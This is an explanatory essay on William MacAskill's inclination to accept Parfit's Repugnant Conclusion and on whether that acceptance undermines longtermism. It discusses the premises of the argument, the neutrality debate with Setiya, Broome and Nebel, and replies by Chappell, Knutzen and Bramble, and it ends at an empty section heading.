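# MacAskill's Acceptance of the Repugnant Conclusion and Its Use Against Longtermism

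## The Repugnant Conclusion and what MacAskill wrote about it

The Repugnant Conclusion is the claim that, for any number of people with an excellent quality of life, a large enough population whose lives are only just worth living would be better. The British philosopher Derek Parfit stated and named it in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit found it repugnant, and philosophers have spent much of the time since trying to avoid it. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and a leading figure in the effective altruism movement, wrote that he inclines towards accepting it. The book also argues for longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is one of the key moral priorities of our time, and critics have since used his statement against longtermism as a whole.

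*William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future* (Plant, 2023), an academic review of the book, lists the three premises of MacAskill's case for longtermism: future people count, there could be lots of them, and we can make their lives go better. The Repugnant Conclusion comes up much later, in chapter 8, on population ethics, which compares outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist. In a passage from page 168, quoted in *Good Breeding, Population Ethics and all that* (Schliesser, 2023), MacAskill calls population ethics crucial for longtermism because it affects how we should evaluate the end of civilisation. If an extra happy life makes the world better, extinction forfeits an enormous amount of good; otherwise the loss looks much smaller.

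MacAskill argues against the intuition of neutrality, the idea that creating a person with a good life makes the world neither better nor worse in itself. He then defends the total view, which holds that one population is better than another if its total welfare is greater, whether the increase comes from better lives or more lives. A person's welfare level is how good their life is for them, on a scale where lives above zero are worth living and lives below zero are not.

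The total view implies the Repugnant Conclusion. Ten billion people at welfare 100 have a total welfare of 1 trillion, so any population of more than 1 trillion people at welfare 1 has a larger total. Rejecting the total view does not by itself avoid the conclusion, because there are also arguments for it that do not assume that view.

### From three premises to the conclusion

MacAskill's argument uses three premises, whose wording Grilo (2022), in *What is your confidence in the premises of the Repugnant Conclusion?*, reproduces from the chapter:

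- Dominance Addition: if everyone in a population becomes better off and some further people with positive welfare join them, the world has improved.
- Non-Anti-Egalitarianism: if two populations are the same size, and one has a higher average, a higher total and perfect equality, that one is better.
- Transitivity: if X is better than Y, and Y is better than Z, then X is better than Z.

Huemer (2008) gave essentially the same proof before MacAskill's book, in *In Defence of Repugnance*, adapting one of Parfit's. He called the first premise the Benign Addition Principle and took the name of the second from the economist Yew-Kwang Ng.

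MacAskill starts from World A, ten billion people with blissful lives, and moves to A+, where those people are even better off and ten billion others have lives that are good but much less so. World B has as many people as A+, all equally well off, with a higher average and total. With numbers, and one further round added, the worlds look like this:

| World | Inhabitants | Total welfare | Average |
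|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 billion at 100 | 1,000 billion | 100 |
| A+ | 10 billion at 101, 10 billion at 60 | 1,610 billion | 80.5 |
| B | 20 billion at 85 | 1,700 billion | 85 |
| B+ | 20 billion at 86, 20 billion at 40 | 2,520 billion | 63 |
| C | 40 billion at 64 | 2,560 billion | 64 |

A+ is better than A by Dominance Addition, because the original people each gain a point and the newcomers have lives well worth living. B is better than A+ by Non-Anti-Egalitarianism. So B is better than A by Transitivity, although nobody in B is as well off as anybody in A. The same two moves lead from B to C.

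The process can be repeated with any population at any welfare level. Each round raises everyone's welfare by 5 per cent, adds three newcomers per existing person at a quarter of the previous level, and then levels everybody at half the previous level. The average before levelling is 45 per cent of the previous level, so levelling at 50 per cent raises both the average and the total, as the premise requires. Each round quadruples the population and halves its welfare level. Six rounds take C from 64 to 1, leaving about 164 trillion people with lives barely worth living, and the premises imply that this world is better than A.

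That is far more people than the argument needs. If the ten billion people in World A are raised to welfare 101 and 1.2 trillion people are added at welfare 0.1, the total is 1,130 billion and the average is about 0.93. Putting everyone at welfare 1 raises the total to 1,210 billion. So a world of 1.21 trillion people at welfare 1 is already better than World A, and that population is close to the minimum of just over 1 trillion that the total view sets.

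Accepting the three premises is not the same as accepting the total view. Grilo points out that the Very Repugnant Conclusion, which the total view implies, doesn't follow from them. According to this conclusion, a large enough number of barely good lives, together with any number of lives of terrible suffering, is better than a population of excellent lives. The premises only add people with positive welfare, so they never lead to a world that contains such suffering.

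The proof also needs a fourth premise, that welfare adds up like ordinary numbers. Most people in this debate assume this. But Michael St. Jules points out in a comment on Grilo's post that if some lives are so good that no amount of mediocre welfare can add up to them, then levelling those lives down never raises the total, so Non-Anti-Egalitarianism does not apply.

### What it costs to avoid it

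Anyone who ranks population A highest must reject one of the premises, and MacAskill thinks the available alternatives to those premises are worse than the Repugnant Conclusion.

Critics of the argument usually attack Dominance Addition. Huemer defends it by asking what the people concerned would want. The original inhabitants of A would prefer A+ because they gain from it, and the newcomers would be glad to have their lives, which are worth living. Even someone who refuses to count the newcomers should agree that A+ is better, since everyone who exists in both worlds gains. St. Jules objects that the ranking of A and A+ may depend on what else is possible. If B is also available, the people at 60 in A+ could have had 85, and perhaps they are wronged in A+ in a way that makes it worse than A. Grilo replies that whether A+ is better than A depends only on how those two worlds differ. They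 disagree about whether a world's value depends on which alternatives are available, and people who already think of ethics in terms of what we owe to particular individuals will find that dependence less strange than Grilo does.

The average view gives up Dominance Addition wholesale. It measures a population of $n$ people by

$$V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i w_i$$

where $w_i$ is each person's welfare. A trillion lives at 1 average 1, so they never beat A. But suppose 1,000 people live at 100, and the choice is between adding 100 people at welfare 1 and adding five people at −50. Adding the hundred brings the average down to 91. Adding the five brings it down only to about 99.3. On the average view, then, it is better to create five people whose lives are full of suffering than a hundred people whose lives are worth living. Philosophers call this the Sadistic Conclusion.

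The critical-level view runs into the same problem by another route. It sums welfare, but first subtracts a fixed amount $c$ from every life:

$$V = \sum_i (w_i - c)$$

With $c = 5$, a life at welfare 1 counts as −4, so no number of such lives can outweigh World A. But adding 100 people at welfare 1 counts as 100 × (1 − 5) = −400, while adding five people at −50 counts as 5 × (−50 − 5) = −275, so adding the suffering lives is again better. Huemer points out an even harsher implication, that a world containing only people in torment can be better than a world containing only people with lives worth living. A million people in torment at −100 count as −105 million, while 27 million people at welfare 1 count as −108 million. The original worry also returns at a higher welfare level, because lives at welfare 6 count for 1 each and 951 billion of them outweigh World A. How bad that is depends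 on how good a life at welfare 6 is.

Parfit tried giving up Non-Anti-Egalitarianism instead. On the view he called perfectionism, losing one of the best things in life (his example was Mozart's music) makes the world worse even if it brings a great net benefit to the people affected. Huemer objects that Haydn is only slightly inferior to Mozart, others are only slightly inferior to Haydn, and it is hard to see where in this series there could be an unbridgeable gap in value. St. Jules raises a more ordinary version of the worry, noting that levelling can mean bringing one person down from a superb life to a marginal one so that a vast number of others gain something they barely notice. Devin Kalish answers that one can split the levelling into many small steps, in each of which as many people gain as lose and the gainers gain more than the losers lose. Someone who accepts every small step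 must accept the large one or deny Transitivity.

A few philosophers, including Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels, deny that "better than" is transitive. The standard reply is the money pump argument. If you prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, a trader can charge you a small fee for each swap until you have what you started with but less money, and then repeat the cycle.

In 2000 the Swedish philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved that no theory can avoid all of these problems. His impossibility theorem starts from conditions that nearly everyone would want a ranking of populations to meet. A population in which everyone is better off should rank above one of the same size in which everyone is worse off. The ranking should avoid both the Repugnant Conclusion and the Sadistic Conclusion, and it should not put a population whose members are equally well off below an unequal one of the same size with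 less welfare. Arrhenius showed that no ranking can satisfy all of these conditions together with a couple of similarly modest ones. So every theory of population ethics has at least one implication that most people find very hard to accept. The theorem doesn't show which implication to accept, so it doesn't prove the Repugnant Conclusion. But it does mean that the conclusion's repugnance isn't enough by itself to reject a theory, because every rival theory also has a repugnant implication.

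### How far MacAskill commits himself

MacAskill describes accepting the Repugnant Conclusion as "the view that I incline towards". He calls the premises behind it "close to indisputable" on page 181, but five pages later he writes that there is still "deep disagreement" among philosophers about the right view of population ethics. He also says nobody should be extremely confident of any view in the field. In practice, he proposes a compromise between theories under moral uncertainty, not the pure total view. Huemer, by contrast, calls the conclusion one of the few genuine and nontrivial theorems of ethics.

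Someone can consistently be nearly sure of each premise and only inclined towards what they entail, because small doubts add up. A person who is 90 per cent confident in each of three premises is only committed to being at least 70 per cent confident that all three are true, and "inclines" is a fair word for that level of confidence.

MacAskill had also signed a public statement on the subject, which he mentions on page 180. In that statement, *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021), 29 scholars, mostly philosophers and economists, agreed that implying the Repugnant Conclusion is not enough to show that a theory is inadequate. They also agreed that the fact that many plausible principles imply it is no reason to doubt that ethics is coherent, and that other properties of theories matter and may prove decisive.

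The signatories neither endorse nor oppose the Repugnant Conclusion or the total view, and they back no population policy. They take a position on whether a theory must avoid the conclusion, but not on whether avoiding it is desirable. Their reasons differ. Some think the intuition against the conclusion is unreliable, and some read the impossibility theorems as arguments in its favour. Others think that theories which imply it need never recommend anything repugnant in practice, since populations of the required size may never be possible. Still others doubt that "a life barely worth living" is well defined. Each signatory accepts at least one of the arguments in the paper, and some reject several.

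So MacAskill's signature is much weaker evidence of his view than his own sentence in the book. Plant worries that telling general readers about the statement might suggest that philosophers have grudgingly agreed to accept the total view, when many still regard it as a non-starter. He seems to me right about how readers would take the passage, and including the statement's own list of disclaimers would have been the obvious remedy.

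### Hyde's objection

B.V.E. Hyde thinks MacAskill has misunderstood the problem. In *The Problem with Longtermism*, Hyde (2023) writes that the only reason the book gives for accepting the conclusion is that its premises are nearly indisputable, and that this is what makes the argument a paradox. If the premises were doubtful, the conclusion would trouble no one. On this account, citing their plausibility restates the puzzle and gives no reason to accept the conclusion.

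Hyde is partly right. The three premises and the denial of the Repugnant Conclusion each look true, but they can't all be. Logic requires us to drop at least one, but it doesn't determine which. Hyde is wrong, though, to treat the plausibility of the premises as no reason at all to accept the conclusion. Calling the problem a paradox doesn't show that the reasons against the conclusion are stronger. Hyde also leaves out the second part of MacAskill's case, which is his judgment that the rival theories have worse consequences.

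The objection calls for a way to tell when to accept an argument's unwelcome conclusion and when to decide that the argument must be flawed, and Huemer offers one. He grants that it is sometimes rational to reject an argument without being able to find the flaw. For example, we know that things move, even if we can't find the mistake in Zeno's paradoxes, which seem to prove otherwise. But he thinks an intuition is open to revision when it conflicts with other firm and widely shared intuitions, when we can explain how people might have formed it by mistake, when several independent arguments tell against it, when little else supports it, and when the contrary view has a natural explanation. Our confidence that things move easily survives this test. Huemer argues that all five conditions apply to the intuition against the Repugnant Conclusion.

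He gives four reasons for the mistake. When we compare the two worlds, we tend to imagine living in them, and we would rather live in A. We also can't picture the difference between a billion people and a trillion. Third, we are bad at seeing what tiny quantities add up to. A sheet of paper a thousandth of an inch thick would be about 18 million miles thick if folded in half fifty times, but most people guess less than a hundred feet. Finally, we can easily imagine a slightly bad life when the example calls for a slightly good one.

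None of this shows that the conclusion is true, and a defender of the intuition can say that judgements about levelling a trillion people are no more trustworthy than judgements about creating them. But we can also test Non-Anti-Egalitarianism on twenty people, ten at 101 and ten at 60, by asking whether all twenty at 85 would be better. The intuition against the Repugnant Conclusion arises only at population sizes nobody can picture. Parfit seems to have reached a similar view late in life. Zuber and colleagues quote him calling his earlier reasoning a "mistake", because one can't justifiably reject strong arguments just by saying that their conclusions are implausible.

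A better way to resist the conclusion is to say which premise fails and why, and MacAskill has recently tried hardest to do so. *The Saturation View* (2026), which he published with Forethought in April 2026, presents a draft theory he developed with the philosopher Christian Tarsney. The theory starts from the idea that variety is valuable in itself, so the millionth near-copy of an experience adds less to the world than the first. In his toy model, experiences fall into nine cells, and each cell contributes $x/(x+1)$ to the value of the world, where $x$ is the welfare concentrated there. A cell's contribution therefore stays below 1, however much welfare it contains. Barely positive experiences contribute to only one cell, so any number of them together is worth less than 1, while a varied population with excellent experiences can approach 9. The Repugnant Conclusion is therefore false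 in the model. Dominance Addition and Non-Anti-Egalitarianism, as the 2022 book states them, are also false, because they fail when the supposedly better world has much less variety.

The summary in the newsletter version of Forethought's *The Saturation View* lists the Repugnant Conclusion among the major problems for the total view, which is quite different from calling the premises close to indisputable. However, MacAskill doesn't say that anyone should believe the new theory outright, and he admits that he built the restriction on barely positive experiences partly to get the result he wanted. He also names a serious drawback. Because suffering saturates too, adding a vast amount of similar suffering to a world that already contains enough of it can count for less than adding one barely good life.

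Even this theory doesn't get rid of the conclusion entirely. Forethought's longer draft applies the theory to experiences rather than whole lives, as MacAskill prefers. It therefore still implies that a huge population of people with "rollercoaster" lives, in which great joy and great suffering almost cancel out, can be better than an excellent one. MacAskill accepts that version and says it doesn't strike him as repugnant.

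## Setiya's objection and the dispute over neutrality

Kieran Setiya, a philosopher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reviewed *What We Owe the Future* in "The New Moral Mathematics", published in the *Boston Review* in August 2022. He grants that the three premises of longtermism are simple, and thinks most people who worry about climate change would accept them. But he objects to MacAskill's conclusion that we should try to make future civilisation big, which he argues rests on "contentious, counterintuitive claims" in population ethics.

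His argument depends heavily on those claims. If humanity survives another million years at a tenth of its present population, about 8 trillion more people will live. Cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million is then worth 8 million lives in expectation, so on a utilitarian count it is better than saving a million people today. The argument only works if each of those 8 trillion lives counts as a gain.

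Setiya quickly dismisses the total view because it implies the Repugnant Conclusion, and he sides with the intuition of neutrality. In the central passage, quoted in *Neutrality about creating good lives* (Steele 2022), he writes that extra lives "don't make the world a better place, all by themselves". He thinks we should welcome a person's existence once they are born, but we needn't have thought beforehand that it would improve the world. A reviewer in City Journal asks how adding something good, with nothing bad alongside it, could fail to be an improvement.

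### MacAskill's argument against neutrality

Neutrality is strongly intuitive. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote in 1973 that we are "in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making ...". Broome (2005), in *Should We Value Population?*, gives the example of road safety. Someone saved by a safer road may go on to have a whole line of descendants. Their total welfare would far exceed the survivor's, but economists leave it out when they put a value on road safety. Broome argues that a shortage of resources can't explain this omission, because existing people use resources too, and we don't want to be rid of them.

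Nobody is neutral about adding a life full of suffering, so Broome applies the intuition only to a neutral range of welfare levels. This range starts somewhere above a bad life and may have no upper limit.

MacAskill's argument against neutrality, on pages 176–177 of the book, concerns a couple deciding whether to have a child. Wolfendale (2022), in *practical reasoning*, sets out the case. The woman has a vitamin deficiency, so a child conceived now would suffer from migraines. If she takes supplements and waits, the child will be free of them. The argument then runs:

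1. Having no child is exactly as good as having the child with migraines.
2. Having no child is exactly as good as having the healthy child.
3. So having the child with migraines is exactly as good as having the healthy child.

The last line is false, since it's clearly better to wait. Broome had made the same argument years earlier, except that in his version the same extra person exists in both outcomes and is better off in one of them. In MacAskill's version the couple would have a different child if they waited, so someone could reply that the healthy child's life is better for nobody in particular, a reply that Broome's version rules out.

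Setiya replies that neutrality means having a child with a good enough life is on a par with having none, not exactly equal to it. He compares this to a choice of career. Being a philosopher is on a par with being a poet, but it doesn't follow that being a philosopher is equally good whatever the pay. If the two careers were exactly equal, a small pay rise for philosophers would make philosophy the better choice, but if they are on a par, it need not. A well-paid philosophy job is better than a badly paid one, and both can be on a par with poetry.

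This removes the first two lines of the argument as stated. If we rewrite them with "on a par with", the third line no longer follows, because two things can each be on a par with something else without being on a par with each other. Some of Setiya's critics have complained that this violates transitivity, but it doesn't violate the transitivity of "better than", which MacAskill's proof of the Repugnant Conclusion uses. So Setiya's answer to this particular argument succeeds. Broome had already considered that answer and rejected it for other reasons, and Rabinowicz (2009) defended it against him in *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality*, using "incommensurate" where Setiya uses "on a par".

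*Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition* (2025) instead keeps exact equality but treats adding a person as neutral only if no other outcome would have been better for that person. This blocks the first line of Broome's version, because the person who gets the worse life could have had the better one. MacAskill's version needs a looser restriction, since the child with migraines could never have been the healthy child. Either restriction makes the value of an outcome depend on what else was possible, as St. Jules's objection to Dominance Addition also does.

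Wolfendale rejects the method of ranking outcomes. He thinks the couple are under a conditional obligation: if they choose to have a child, they should conceive it in a way that avoids the migraines. This gives the right answer without comparing having either child with having no child. MacAskill also points out that any long-term policy changes who will be born, so neutrality seems to imply that no climate policy can make the future better. Wolfendale replies that we can have obligations to whoever comes after us without having them to specific people. Broome would not object to the conditional obligation, at least, because he says that his argument concerns the goodness of outcomes and that neutrality may survive as a claim about what we ought to do. But Setiya says that extra lives don't make the world better, which is a claim about outcomes.

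### Greedy neutrality

Broome's main objection to the parity reading is that it makes neutrality "greedy". Rabinowicz illustrates it with a tiny population:

| World | Adam | Eve | Cain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 4 | – |
| Cain added | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Shared | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Suppose that 1 and 3 both lie in the neutral range. Then Original is not better than Cain added. Shared is better than Cain added, because its total is 9 instead of 8 and everyone is equally well off. If Original were better than Shared, it would also be better than Cain added, so Original is not better than Shared. But moving from Original to Shared takes a point from Eve, and the only other change is the arrival of a person whose existence is supposed to be neutral. Broome thinks that a bad thing and a neutral thing should together be bad, but here the two together do not make things worse.

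With a precise version of the view we can see how large the swallowed losses can be. Nebel (2015), in *Incommensurability in Population Ethics*, discusses one that builds on the critical-level view. Instead of subtracting one fixed level from every life, it tries every level $c$ in the neutral range. A population with welfare levels $x_i$ is at least as good as one with levels $y_j$ only if

$$\sum_i (x_i - c) \ge \sum_j (y_j - c)\quad\text{for every such } c.$$

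If the answer changes with $c$, the two populations are on a par. Suppose that in one world a hundred people have welfare 80, and in a second world the same people have welfare 10 and 10,000 other people exist at 2. With $c = 0$, the second world has the higher total, 21,000 to 8,000. With $c = 5$, its total is far lower, −29,500 to 7,500. So the two are on a par, and the second world is no worse even though everyone in the original population has lost seven-eighths of their welfare. Broome worries about a real case of this kind. Global warming will kill tens of millions of people, but it will also change how many people are ever born. If that change is neutral, he thinks we would have to conclude that warming is probably not bad.

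Neutrality also offsets gains, and this blocks MacAskill's proof. Moving from World A to A+ gives ten billion people one extra point each and adds ten billion people at 60. At any $c$ above 61, the added people lower the total value by more than the original people's gains raise it. If the neutral range extends above 61, A+ isn't better than A, and Dominance Addition is false.

Steele uses this against Setiya's example. Setiya writes that most of us think world peace is better than the death of 99 per cent of humanity, which is in turn better than extinction. He disagrees with longtermists about which of the two gaps is larger. But Steele argues that, on the parity reading, peace and extinction are plausibly on a par. Suppose peace lifts the 8 billion people now alive from 10 to 80, a gain of 560 billion, and 8 trillion people at 80 then follow them. With $c = 81$, each of those future lives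 counts as −1, and together they subtract 8 trillion. So peace isn't better than extinction, even though it is much better for everyone now alive and the people who come later have excellent lives.

That calculation assumes that the neutral range reaches 81 and that populations of the same size are ranked by total wellbeing. Setiya could reject the second assumption and give priority to people who already exist. He would then have to say that a small gain for them can outweigh a larger gain for people who will exist anyway, which is hard to reconcile with caring about "those who will exist". The philosopher Elliott Thornley strengthens the objection by showing that, on views with a neutral range, even adding lives that contain nothing good or bad can stop goodness or badness elsewhere from making an outcome better or worse overall.

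A defender of parity might say that all parity is greedy. Someone who leaves poetry for a philosophy job with slightly lower pay loses money but may be no worse off. That seems fine because philosophy offers things that poetry doesn't, and these can make up for the lost money. But if extra lives really add nothing to the value of the world, they can't make up for Eve's loss.

### What parity needs

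Nebel argues that this is a general problem. His example of parity is Einstein and Bach, neither of whom was the greater genius. A slightly better Bach, who had lived to finish *The Art of the Fugue*, would still not have been a greater genius than Einstein. They are hard to rank because each surpasses the other in some respect, and there is no exact rate for weighing physics against music. Nebel proposes that two things are on a par only if each is better than the other in some way.

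The poet and the philosopher meet that condition. Having a child and staying childless also meet it for most couples. But Setiya needs parity between a world with an extra happy person and an otherwise identical world without them. As Broome had noted, one of these worlds just has more of the same value than the other. It is difficult to name any respect in which the smaller world is better, so the City Journal reviewer's question was a good one.

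Nebel considers several answers to it. One is to treat each value of $c$ as a separate respect in which a population can be better, but he thinks this makes no more sense than treating each pundit's opinion as a respect in which someone can be a better president. Parfit at one time suggested that populations of different sizes are only roughly comparable, so that each added life creates a margin of imprecision that its value must exceed. Nebel replies that slightly bad lives should then fall inside the margin too, so one person at −1 would be no better than two people at −1, which is plainly wrong. Parfit later dropped the suggestion, partly because of Nebel's arguments.

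Rabinowicz attributes the parity to what a life contains. A life with both joy and suffering may be on a par with never existing, because no exact amount of joy makes up for a given amount of suffering. This is more promising, but it doesn't cover every case. Nebel imagines a lizard whose whole life is two minutes of mild pleasure. The lizard has no suffering for the pleasure to make up for, so the view doesn't explain why its life would be neutral.

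Other values could still create a real conflict, for instance if extra people raise total welfare but also increase inequality. Nebel accepts that this might produce parity. But it wouldn't when the extra people are exactly as well off as everyone else, and Setiya's neutrality is meant to cover that case too.

None of this establishes the total view. Broome reluctantly gives up the intuition of neutrality and concludes that there is a single neutral level, though its exact position is vague. If that level is well above zero, adding lives barely worth living makes the world worse.

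### Chappell's reply and a rejoinder

Richard Yetter Chappell, a philosopher who defends utilitarianism, thinks Setiya offers readers a false choice between the total view, which implies the Repugnant Conclusion, and neutrality, for which Setiya mentions no drawbacks. Chappell believes neutrality's drawbacks are worse, because if good lives add no value, a future utopia is no better than a lifeless rock.

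Chappell also points out that neutrality only partly avoids the Repugnant Conclusion. It doesn't imply that the huge population of barely good lives is better than utopia, but it doesn't imply that utopia is better either. In MacAskill's proof, World A has ten billion people at 100 and the rival world has 1.21 trillion at 1. The rival ranks higher with $c = 0$ and World A ranks higher with $c = 5$, so they are on a par. Nebel calls this the Weak Repugnant Conclusion, and notes that neutrality also implies a weak form of the Sadistic Conclusion. For example, adding one person at −1 is on a par with adding a hundred people at 1.

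Chappell thinks a satisfactory theory would rank utopia above both the barren rock and the world of barely good lives. The total view ranks it above only the barren rock, and neutrality ranks it above neither. He would instead look at theories on which extra lives count for less as the population grows, or on which only excellent lives are sure to improve the world.

Another of his examples is weaker. He says that, on neutrality, a good enough party for people alive today could more than make up for the extinction of everyone after them. That follows if future lives count for exactly nothing. On Setiya's reading, an ordinary party followed by extinction would be on a par with survival, not better than it. That is still an unattractive result, and Chappell invites anyone who doubts it to imagine Cleopatra making the choice two thousand years ago. One defender of neutrality objected that the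 fact that people don't want to die isn't obviously a reason to have created them. Chappell answered that he meant that we are glad to have come into existence. The defender replied that when we imagine Cleopatra's choice we picture being deprived of our lives, whereas people who never exist are deprived of nothing. The defender added that someone can be glad to exist without thinking it important to create others.

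Chappell's best argument concerns a single life. Suppose you could have a century in utopia or an unimaginably long string of drab moments, each only just worth having. Adding up the moments favours the drab life, and most people find that as hard to accept as the Repugnant Conclusion. We can't avoid this result by being neutral about extra good time, because then an early death would be harmless. We therefore need another way to give quality more weight than quantity, and Chappell sees no reason not to use it for populations as well. A defender of neutrality will say that a person who dies young has lost something, while a person who was never conceived has not. That explains why one might be neutral about new people but not about longer lives. However, it doesn't show that we need neutrality to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, which is what Setiya uses it for.

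He also offers an explanation of why neutrality appeals to us. We are allowed to care more about people who already exist, and nobody has to make great sacrifices to create new ones. We can accept both claims and still think that new lives have value, just as we can accept that you have a right to keep your organs and still think that the people who need a transplant matter.

Chappell presents these as puzzles for everyone, because every moral theory has to leave some room for concern about welfare. A critic replied that they are puzzles only for people who believe there is an impartial ranking of all possible populations that holds in every context. The critic accepts that some worlds are better than others and that one population sometimes has more welfare than another. But the impossibility theorems assume a complete ranking and then show that it can't meet every condition. They also assume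 that welfare comes in steps as small as we like. Parfit's bars of different heights and widths have to represent actual societies, and the critic has yet to see a description of those societies that forces anyone into a contradiction. Someone who doesn't accept the ranking can judge concrete cases individually.

Chappell responded by asking whether this means giving up on ethical theory altogether. Perhaps it does, and the critic doesn't mind having an unsystematic ethics. The position is consistent, and the theorems have much less force for anyone who holds it. It helps Setiya less, because he has a general principle about extra lives, and the objections from Broome and Steele require only three or four outcomes, which he would have to compare even without a complete ranking.

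### Continuing the human story

If extra lives don't improve the world, we need another reason to care about extinction, and Setiya offers one. Long Now Boston's *Longtermism at the Crossroads* (2022), a summary of a talk he gave that December, quotes him proposing that "size doesn't matter in itself". For Setiya, what matters is that the human story continues. He thinks survival alone isn't enough, because we have "unfinished business": injustice, ignorance, untapped creativity and our inhibited capacity for love.

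Knutzen (2023), in *Unfinished Business*, develops an idea of this kind in detail, starting from remarks by the philosopher Jonathan Bennett in 1978. Bennett saw no reason to create people for the sake of their happiness, but he thought it would be a shame if humanity's story, which he found exciting, ended soon. He considered this a personal preference. Knutzen tries to show that it reflects a reason other people should share, which is the further development of human culture.

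Knutzen's version differs from Samuel Scheffler's account of why extinction would be bad, which is based on our wish to preserve the things we already value. A culture that never changed again could satisfy that wish. Knutzen thinks progress itself matters, most of all in projects with a goal worth reaching. Science is his main example, since it aims at a systematic understanding of nature. Art has no comparable goal, though it may still be good for art to go on.

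That excludes much of Setiya's list. Untapped creativity doesn't obviously have an end point. Injustice is excluded for a different reason. Our duty to build fair institutions concerns how people should live if there are people, and doesn't require that there be any. Knutzen says that feeding the hungry is more urgent than sending another probe into space, but that finding out whether there is intelligent life elsewhere could be a reason for humanity to continue, while ending hunger could not.

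He also argues that this value is distinct from welfare. He compares a long future with little cultural achievement to a shorter one in which humanity reaches its full potential. Average welfare is the same in both, so the longer future contains more total welfare. Knutzen finds the shorter one more meaningful and thinks that gives us some reason to choose it. A sceptic may ask what the point of an achievement is if it makes nobody's life better. Knutzen has some sympathy with this worry, but he thinks the sceptic is assuming that only welfare matters.

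The view is compatible with neutrality, although Knutzen, who calls his paper exploratory, suspects that the loss of future happy lives is also part of what makes extinction bad. For Setiya, the difficulty is that greedy neutrality can cancel out this new value as well. If the neutral range has no upper limit, there is some $c$ at which the trillions of people who complete science subtract more value than its completion adds, however much that is. An upper limit would solve the problem, but then lives above the limit would make the world better, and the number of people would matter again.

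## Whether longtermism depends on the Repugnant Conclusion

Anyone who wants to use the Repugnant Conclusion to refute longtermism needs an argument like this one:

1. Longtermism is true only if the total view is true.
2. The total view implies the Repugnant Conclusion.
3. The Repugnant Conclusion is false.
4. So longtermism is false.

The argument is valid, and nobody disputes that the total view implies the Repugnant Conclusion. MacAskill replies that the conclusion may well be true. A longtermist could also deny that longtermism needs the total view, in which case the conclusion's repugnance wouldn't count against longtermism. The critic therefore has to show more than that the total view supports longtermism, because other views might support it too.

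### Better lives and more lives

Longtermists have two aims. One, which philosophers call trajectory change, is to make future people's lives better than they would otherwise be, for instance by preventing a dictatorship that would last for millennia. The other is to prevent extinction, so that there are future people at all.

Suppose 8 trillion people will live after us if humanity survives. The table shows how much welfare is at stake according to each of three views, in trillions of units. The critical level is 5, and the neutral range runs from 0 to 81.

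| View | Future lives at 80, not 50 | Lives at 50, not extinction | Lives at 3, not extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | +240 | +400 | +24 |
| Critical-level | +240 | +360 | −16 |
| Neutral | +240 | on a par | on a par |

All three views agree about trajectory change, because subtracting the same amount from the same number of lives makes no difference to the comparison.

The critical-level row is a counterexample to the claim that longtermism needs the total view. On the critical-level view, no number of lives at welfare 1 can outweigh World A, but survival at welfare 50 is still worth 360 trillion, nine-tenths of its value on the total view. Survival at welfare 3 would be a loss. So a longtermist who holds this view has to believe that future lives will be good, not just barely worth living. MacAskill defends that prediction separately in chapter 9 of his book. The critical-level view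 has other serious problems, including the Sadistic Conclusion, but these are separate from the objection that longtermism depends on the Repugnant Conclusion.

On the neutral view, survival at 50 is no better than extinction, unless the neutral range ends below 50. The case for trajectory change is much less vulnerable to this view. Real policies would change how many people live, so the critical-level subtractions wouldn't cancel exactly. But if the better future has 8.1 trillion people at 80 and the worse one has 8 trillion at 50, the first is still better at every critical level below 2,480. The two would be on a par only if the neutral range had an enormous upper limit, or none.

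Some people who are sympathetic to neutrality go further and doubt that trajectory change is possible. Plant points out that a policy may cause Bob to exist in the far future instead of Angela. This isn't better for Angela, who never exists, and Plant thinks it isn't better for Bob either, since existing is never better for a person than not existing. So the premise that we can improve future people's lives seems false. Anyone who thinks an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody has to accept this. But they also have to say that the couple in MacAskill's example act no worse by having the child with migraines than by waiting for a healthy one.

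### "Bigger Is Better"

MacAskill's own book provides good evidence that his longtermism depends on some contested population ethics. In a section headed "Bigger Is Better", he writes that if future people are sufficiently well off, a civilisation "twice as long or twice as large is twice as good". Bramble (2023), in *The Heart of the Problem with Longtermism*, quotes this passage and argues that longtermists mainly want there to be more happy people. If we learned that an asteroid would destroy the Earth in 200 years, longtermists would want to stop it, rather than conclude that we needn't spend money on the future because nobody will be there to benefit. The idea behind this, which Bramble calls the Heart, is that each new happy being adds intrinsic value to the world.

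Bramble is right that MacAskill relies on the Heart, but the Heart isn't the total view and doesn't imply the Repugnant Conclusion. "Twice as large is twice as good" is also true on the critical-level view. With a critical level of 5, 8 trillion lives at 50 are worth 360 trillion, and 16 trillion are worth 720 trillion. The Repugnant Conclusion follows only if we also assume that lives barely worth living add value, and that enough of them can outweigh any number of excellent lives.

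The real threat to the case for preventing extinction is neutrality. In his *Utilitas* review, Plant calls it a "severe challenge" to longtermism and complains that MacAskill dismisses it quickly without first explaining why anyone finds it attractive. He also thinks the premise "future people count" hides the problem, and that "hypothetical people count" would have been more honest. This criticism seems fair, because a reader can agree that a child cut by broken glass a century from now matters as much as a child today and still not think it's good to create more children.

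Bramble argues against the Heart with two examples. In one, humanity reaches utopia, has nothing left to discover or achieve, and unanimously decides to have no more children. In the other, you have a wand that can create trillions of happy beings in a part of the universe nobody will ever reach, and you put it down without using it. Bramble finds nothing bad in either case, although each choice prevents trillions of happy lives. He thinks extinction today would be deeply sad because it would cut the human story short, and that we mistake this sadness for badness.

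To be consistent, he must then accept a claim that many readers will find harder to believe than the Heart. He accepts MacAskill's argument that if creating a happy being isn't good, creating a miserable one isn't bad. So he holds that waving a second wand, which creates a being in lifelong agony, wouldn't make the world worse. He explains our horror as a reaction to the kind of person who would wave it.

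Bramble also thinks anyone who understood human history and felt appropriately about it would want humanity to continue, and would probably give up "quite a lot" for this. So even a philosopher who rejects the Heart completely can make preventing extinction a priority. Bramble disagrees with MacAskill about how much more we should sacrifice to make the future bigger, if we ever learned how to do that reliably.

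### Compromising between theories

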